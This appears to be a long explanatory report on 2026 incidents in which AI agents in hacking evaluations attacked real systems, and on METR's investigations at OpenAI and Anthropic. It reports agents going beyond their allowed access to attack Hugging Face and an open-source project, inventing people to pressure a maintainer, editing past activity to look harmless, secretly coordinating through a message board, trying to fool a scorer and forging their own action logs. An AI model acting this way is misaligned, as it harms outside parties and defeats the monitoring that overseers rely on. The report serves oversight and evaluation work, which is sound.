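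In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the booby-trapped package, adding evidence that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test network anyway stayed around 45%. Only an explicit statement that a particular machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

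Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real but continued the attack. It mostly assumed that the company was a permitted target because it had the right name and could be reached from the test machine. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that newer models behave better, but the model usually continued the attack when researchers replayed the run, so its restraint may have been luck.

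These experiments are limited because another AI model invented the responses to the replayed actions, and a model placed in the middle of an attack may continue simply because the attack is already under way. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Still, the experiments are good evidence that Mythos 5 did more than make an honest mistake about where it was. Irregular's claim that nothing about the models' behaviour was notable doesn't fit the Mythos 5 incident, though it may be fair for the website with the matching name, which was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it.

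In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so their rate in a real environment could be much lower.

Anthropic says that isolating the machines as planned would have prevented all four incidents, so in that sense the open connection is the more important cause. But a lab can isolate a model only while testing it. Customers use models on the real internet, where the model's own judgement is one of the few protections left. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. It also found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

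### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that helped judge Gray Swan's 2025 contest, had its own incident in late July, which did not involve Irregular. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

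AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

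In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also left accounts and messages online that agents in later runs found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

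AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being careful. It could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

The share of AISI's runs that went wrong, 8%, is far above Irregular's one in 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. AISI openly gave its agents internet access, which they used for their work, while most of Irregular's models probably never tried to go online. AISI also counted lesser actions, such as opening accounts with outside services, as well as attempted attacks. Some of its prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not finish without going beyond the exercise. That error doesn't explain every case, because some agents misbehaved even when their instructions allowed a proper solution.

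AISI noticed much sooner than Irregular or the labs. The run started on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the related runs within an hour. AISI still criticised itself for relying on general security monitoring instead of monitoring the test itself in real time. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

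AISI is a public body that doesn't sell tests to labs, so a supplier's wish to please its customers can't fully explain failures like these. But not selling to labs may have made it easier for AISI to be open. It named the models, counted the actions and listed its own mistakes within a week of finding the problem, while Irregular was still waiting for its customers.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests. Later that month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

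### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them under new rules that it published on August 31. They apply to any organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking, if it uses its own test environment or agents. Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself. In outline, a tester should:

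- run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, connected only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation;
- first ask the model to look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed and which are not;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

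Checking the internet connection would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. Confirming that the tasks could be solved would also have helped, since Opus 4.7 and the research model both looked on the internet when they could not reach their simulated targets. An unreachable target also invalidates the measurement, since even a very capable model will fail.

The rule about prompts is that testers should write instructions instead of descriptions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the machine turns out to be online, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to treat the internet it finds as a simulation.

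This rule will probably help less than the others. In one of Anthropic's replays, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. An instruction at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. But the replays began when the model was already doing harm, and a clear rule at the outset might keep it from starting. AISI's prompt named several systems as off limits but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet.

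The rules could give outside testers more information than they had before, because a tester must see a model's reasoning to monitor it, and OpenAI, for one, has given that access to only some of its assessors. But the rules also give the lab a say in how outsiders test its models, since a tester who thinks a realistic test needs the internet now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a model that strays. This seems reasonable for a test that could damage a stranger's computer, provided the lab doesn't use its say to avoid tests that might embarrass it.

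Anthropic asked its testers to commit to the rules, and in September it called the rules requirements. It has not described any inspections to check that testers follow them, even though the incidents happened because nobody checked.

### Anthropic's own tests, and a missing white paper

Better suppliers would not have solved the whole problem, because Claude also took unintended actions in Anthropic's own tests and everyday work. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude had also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool.

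Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the attacks at Irregular, but it didn't name the organisations or give many details, so outsiders can't check this. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Irregular did something similar after the summer's incidents, and the drawback is the same in both cases, because models that will be used on the web are now tested without it.

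Testers do not yet agree on when that drawback is acceptable. Irregular promised in August to address the question in a white paper on running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Semafor that following every existing best practice might not be enough and that the field probably needs new ones. On November 3, EconoTimes reported that Irregular was still preparing the paper and had not announced a publication date. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December.

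## METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited them, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove confidential information from their report. They still found much that OpenAI had left out of its first account of the attack.

Two of the three worked for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

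### Who pays for METR

Nearly all of METR's income comes from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small paid contract to advise the European AI Office. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

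METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this and the labs' free model access as examples of the conflicting incentives METR faced. METR still accepts free access and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

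METR doesn't depend on the labs' money, and with $71 million in commitments it could probably pay for its own use of public models. But it depends on the labs' goodwill for access to unreleased models and internal records, which no donor can buy.

METR also buys work from others. In December 2023 it offered a bounty for difficult tasks for testing agents, and it pays contractors to write tasks and attempt them, so it can compare models with skilled people. Its best-known result, described in METR's *Why donate?*, is based on these comparisons. It found that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years.

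Like Mercor, METR holds several competing labs' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) promises security tests and audits at least once a year. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Earlier terms

METR had little power under the terms of its first tests for labs. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked readers not to regard its work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. These were informal pilots or research collaborations under NDA and provided no meaningful oversight. In 2025 METR tested GPT-5 under another NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

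METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public information, such as how the companies used the models internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

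The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards and given the models no direct internet access. Agents (separate copies of the models, each working on its own task) got online through an internal server that supplied software packages. They found login credentials left exposed on the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's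 monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company announced on July 21 that its models had done it.

In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more information than the announcement gave, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which had bought attacks on its injury classifier in 2022, posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

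On July 28 METR published a plan for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The next day OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood were assessing this one.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Greenblatt joined METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as a contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resembled questions in METR's plan.

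The agreement left out three other topics from that plan: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI defined the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the team saw dated from July 7 or later. The first visit was supposed to be the only one.

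| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | A first draft, with the full copy of the agents' messages arriving late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

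On the second visit, the team took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and tried to find who had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents that appeared in the transcripts. Such a small sample is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. This simple check led OpenAI to repeat the exercise with around 300 messages. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the team back to see more than four times as many transcripts. On the last visit, the team could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

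The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not use the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not run replays with that model. When Anthropic replayed its incidents at Irregular, it changed its mind about what its models had understood.

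### Redactions and comments

The researchers could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how the unreleased model was trained and how large the agents' budgets were. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text points out a gap.

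OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between August 2 and August 24. Its feedback covered more than secrets and led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, the researchers admit that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone, including its warm praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

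### What the first disclosure had not said

In its July posts, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. It did not mention that the agents had been communicating. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

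OpenAI was the first to describe this message board publicly, at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had been studying it for a week by then, but they could not publish until OpenAI finished reviewing their report. Their main contribution was working out what the agents were doing on the board.

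An ExploitGym task asks the agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code called the flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. An agent with an impossible task used the message board to ask others for help, and within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

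The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flags, so instead of simply submitting them, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to send the others information about it, and probably failed their tasks as a result. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flags were obtained and would have accepted the calculated ones.

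OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents' reasoning and identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. The motive matters for prevention because storing answers more securely can stop a model from stealing them, but not from trying to hide how it got an answer it already has.

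The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, although it had found the Hugging Face credentials itself. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the investigators' report, supports much of this account. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. As in the faulty environments and the tests at Irregular, the models looked for a way around the rules because they could not solve the tasks properly.

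The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can add knowledge even with limited access. How much they added is harder to measure, because OpenAI was investigating at the same time and used their findings in its own report. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusions alone, but the public would then have had to trust them without outside confirmation.

### Falsified records

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which are an investigator's main evidence. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

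At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain such falsified entries. All those the team found were small, obvious experiments, and they seemed aimed at deceiving the scorer rather than people. But more skilful falsification would be harder to spot, and the team's first search for deception missed the practice altogether. The team discovered it only on the third visit, and would have treated all the transcripts as accurate if the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned.

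The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the messages. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but can't rule it out.

### An analyst from the same family

Three people reading full-time would need more than ten years to read the transcripts, even if they averaged only a million tokens each (roughly 750,000 words). Many were several times that length. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

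GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. Its summary of the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

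Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate lies, but warn that they might have missed some. This risk is smaller for the counts of messages and agents than for the account of the agents' motives, because a biased analyst can distort an interpretation more easily than a total. Repeating part of the analysis with another lab's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed that model to read the transcripts.

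### The dispute over independence

Some readers objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had set the dates, limited the questions, withheld the main model and kept the right to redact. It could also refuse to invite METR again if it disliked the result. These critics thought the researchers had done well in the circumstances, and mainly blamed OpenAI for imposing the terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary.

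OpenAI used the word "independent" for the work in August, but so did the investigators in the title of their report. The investigators disclosed the restrictions in detail, which is how the critics knew about them.

METR's dependence on OpenAI for access was a bigger problem than payment. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models worth roughly $400,000, about twice the original value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama. The team used the models for the investigation itself, so the free use was hardly a reward, and METR could have afforded the bill. But only OpenAI could raise the limits on how fast the team could process data, or provide a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that didn't refuse to discuss hacking.

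The investigators also had no power over a release. The unreleased model was never meant for the public, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and the agreement barred them from assessing OpenAI's fixes.

The critics' objection to the scope is stronger, because the scope kept the investigators from examining why nobody had stopped the agents earlier, which was the most awkward question for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test were inside Hugging Face's systems.

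OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. But the investigators had no mandate to ask who made that decision or what those people knew. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and they were barred from examining the days after July 13, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The argument for accepting OpenAI's invitation is that the realistic alternative in July was no outside investigation. Nobody in the dispute has cited a law that obliged OpenAI to let METR in, and waiting for ideal terms could have taken months. Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and OpenAI did give them more time and data when they showed that they needed it. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't justify the limits on scope, since OpenAI could have allowed questions about its safeguards without revealing how it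 trains its models.

METR kept its access after publishing the report. In October, it said that one METR employee and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. That work covered part of what the July agreement had excluded. METR's later investigation at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks.

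## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims about its models for a year by then. During that year, it gained much more access to the company, and the rules about what it could publish changed.

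### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. The first one METR reviewed, in October 2025, was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. METR's reviewers read drafts with and without redactions, so they knew what the public couldn't see (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

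In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. That month METR also said that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's next review was much less favourable. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the way the survey framed its questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A more basic problem was that Anthropic had overlooked how much a model could speed up AI research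 before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR published one review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's planned revisions. It recommended that people read the first, which kept Anthropic's mistakes on the record. Opus 4.6 was already in use, so the criticism could improve Anthropic's argument without affecting the release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, and that METR did not assess whether leaving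 them out was appropriate.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In August 2026 Anthropic produced a new risk report, and METR reviewed two parts of it separately. The first review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report.

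Anthropic could have redacted any part of METR's review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but these changes did not affect its conclusions.

That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes a series of reviews hard to judge. If a lab blocked one review in five, the public would see only the other four, each with a truthful statement that the lab had removed nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked a review. Jurkovic and his colleagues had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement, and they expected the terms for METR's later work to be different.

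### The autumn terms

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and use of internal tools.

Anthropic's reasoning was that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that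 an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

METR had set out its own approach to such work a day earlier, on October 14. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR does not mention Anthropic having a right to veto the whole report.

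METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As OpenAI had done in the summer, Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not own shares in the lab they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part, but the operational part is more doubtful because its staff worked on Anthropic's equipment with data that only Anthropic could provide. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, and this one may be impossible to remove from any investigation inside a company.

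### How METR measured the speed-up

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's time. The three researchers at OpenAI had spent a combined 18 working days on site. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance.

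METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's announcement also came nine weeks into the eleven-week project, so METR may not have had employee-like access for most of it.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff on the project agreed.

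The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, so researchers can compare models that weren't all tested on the same ones. METR compared how fast the index rose before October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
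| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made almost two years of its former progress in one year, while at 1.1 times it would have made about five extra weeks' worth. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

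METR also had to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, AI would account for about eight of the extra ten. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

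News reports left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a measurement of all its work. METR had estimated progress on tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well that estimate applies to long projects where even experts disagree about what counts as a good result.

Access to unreleased models improved the estimate. Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from the public models alone. By his account, the internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. He adds that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which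 makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

### What the public can't check

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most persuasive. Anthropic said the restrictions were meant to protect confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

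Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. METR had seen how much computing power the company devoted to each area of training, and a competitor could use those figures to improve its own models. If AI development is already dangerously fast, helping competitors catch up could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed for safety reasons alone.

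The public index is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate. METR's own figure is about twice the old rate, and readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see to be more confident in that figure than the range allows. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one.

Readers have to trust METR even more on its forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to slow AI development, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

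METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have settled the matter, but a second opinion helps most when evidence is ambiguous. METR's word would be nearly as good as the redacted pages if they contained a simple count, but they call for judgement, and another group of experts might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

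### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered that section of the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. A lab sets such a threshold in advance so that it has time to prepare before the risk becomes serious.

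In the public version of its report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure might be only 1.5% below two.

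Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. After reading it alongside Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

METR can evidently publish a finding that contradicts the lab it is investigating, even when the lab has the right to redact. But Anthropic may not have minded this finding much. It had conceded in private that it might have passed a factor of two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued publicly in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, and METR's result supports his argument. The May review is better evidence of METR's freedom, because in it METR criticised the quality of Anthropic's reasoning and exposed a counting error. Neither case shows what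 would happen if METR found a serious danger in a model that Anthropic planned to release the following week.

The timing also reduced the finding's value as a warning. METR published it 16 weeks after July 15, and Anthropic kept developing new models in the meantime.

### More access, more secrets

| Review | What METR worked from | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | The parts that Anthropic redacted from its own report |
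| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic's report and some non-public material | Internal tests and monitoring, and the survey beyond a summary |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Nothing that METR had written |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last two reviews appeared 16 days apart. Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it, perhaps because it had given METR little that was worth removing. By November, METR knew far more and had to leave out much of what it knew.

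The subject of the investigation probably matters as much as the amount of access. It is hard to explain how fast a lab is improving its models without discussing how it trains them, which is what competitors most want to know. But an evaluator can usually describe a model's attempt to deceive its users without revealing anything about how the model was trained.

The share of the evidence that a lab redacts is therefore a poor measure of its openness. A lab could redact nothing by showing evaluators only what it was willing to publish. The November report is heavily redacted, but it still gave the public an estimate based on unreleased models and a list of topics on which evidence exists. A more useful measure is what an evaluator could conclude only with the secret material.

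### Who else could read the evidence

One remedy would be to give the full report to a government body in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would hardly apply, since a legislature does not train competing models. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. On November 27 a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, though it has limited power over a company based in San Francisco. METR's home page listed no reply as of December 5.

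Politicians could check in general terms whether the redacted pages support METR's conclusions, but most would need help interpreting data on model training. The UK AI Security Institute has staff who could interpret it, but METR names the institute as a partner, so it would not be an entirely independent judge of METR's work. If politicians or the institute announced only that they had read the report and were satisfied, the public would have to trust a second institution as well.

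The most direct way to address the ambiguity would be for another evaluator to examine the same evidence and write down its interpretation before reading METR's. Anthropic already has relationships with other evaluators. But each additional organisation that holds the secrets gives thieves another target, as Mercor's customers discovered. METR has automated systems that escalate any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours (METR, 2026), and a new evaluator would need comparable protection.

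Anthropic could also publish more without revealing its methods. For example, it could set its training compute in one month at 100 and report later months relative to that, so competitors would learn how fast its compute had grown but not how much it had. It could also set a date for lifting the redactions, since training secrets lose their value as better methods replace them. This would help historians and researchers more than policymakers, because if progress has doubled in speed, evidence released after a year would describe models two years out of date by the old standard.

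None of these measures would provide agreed rules for interpreting the evidence. When an accountant audits a company's books in private, the public doesn't need to see every invoice because the accountant can apply publicly known standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. She was giving her own views rather than METR's, six weeks before the November report. METR's estimates support her argument, since they range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed one index. Until there are agreed rules, people outside the lab need to see the evidence to judge whether an evaluator has interpreted it well.

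### The inquiry into the hacking incidents

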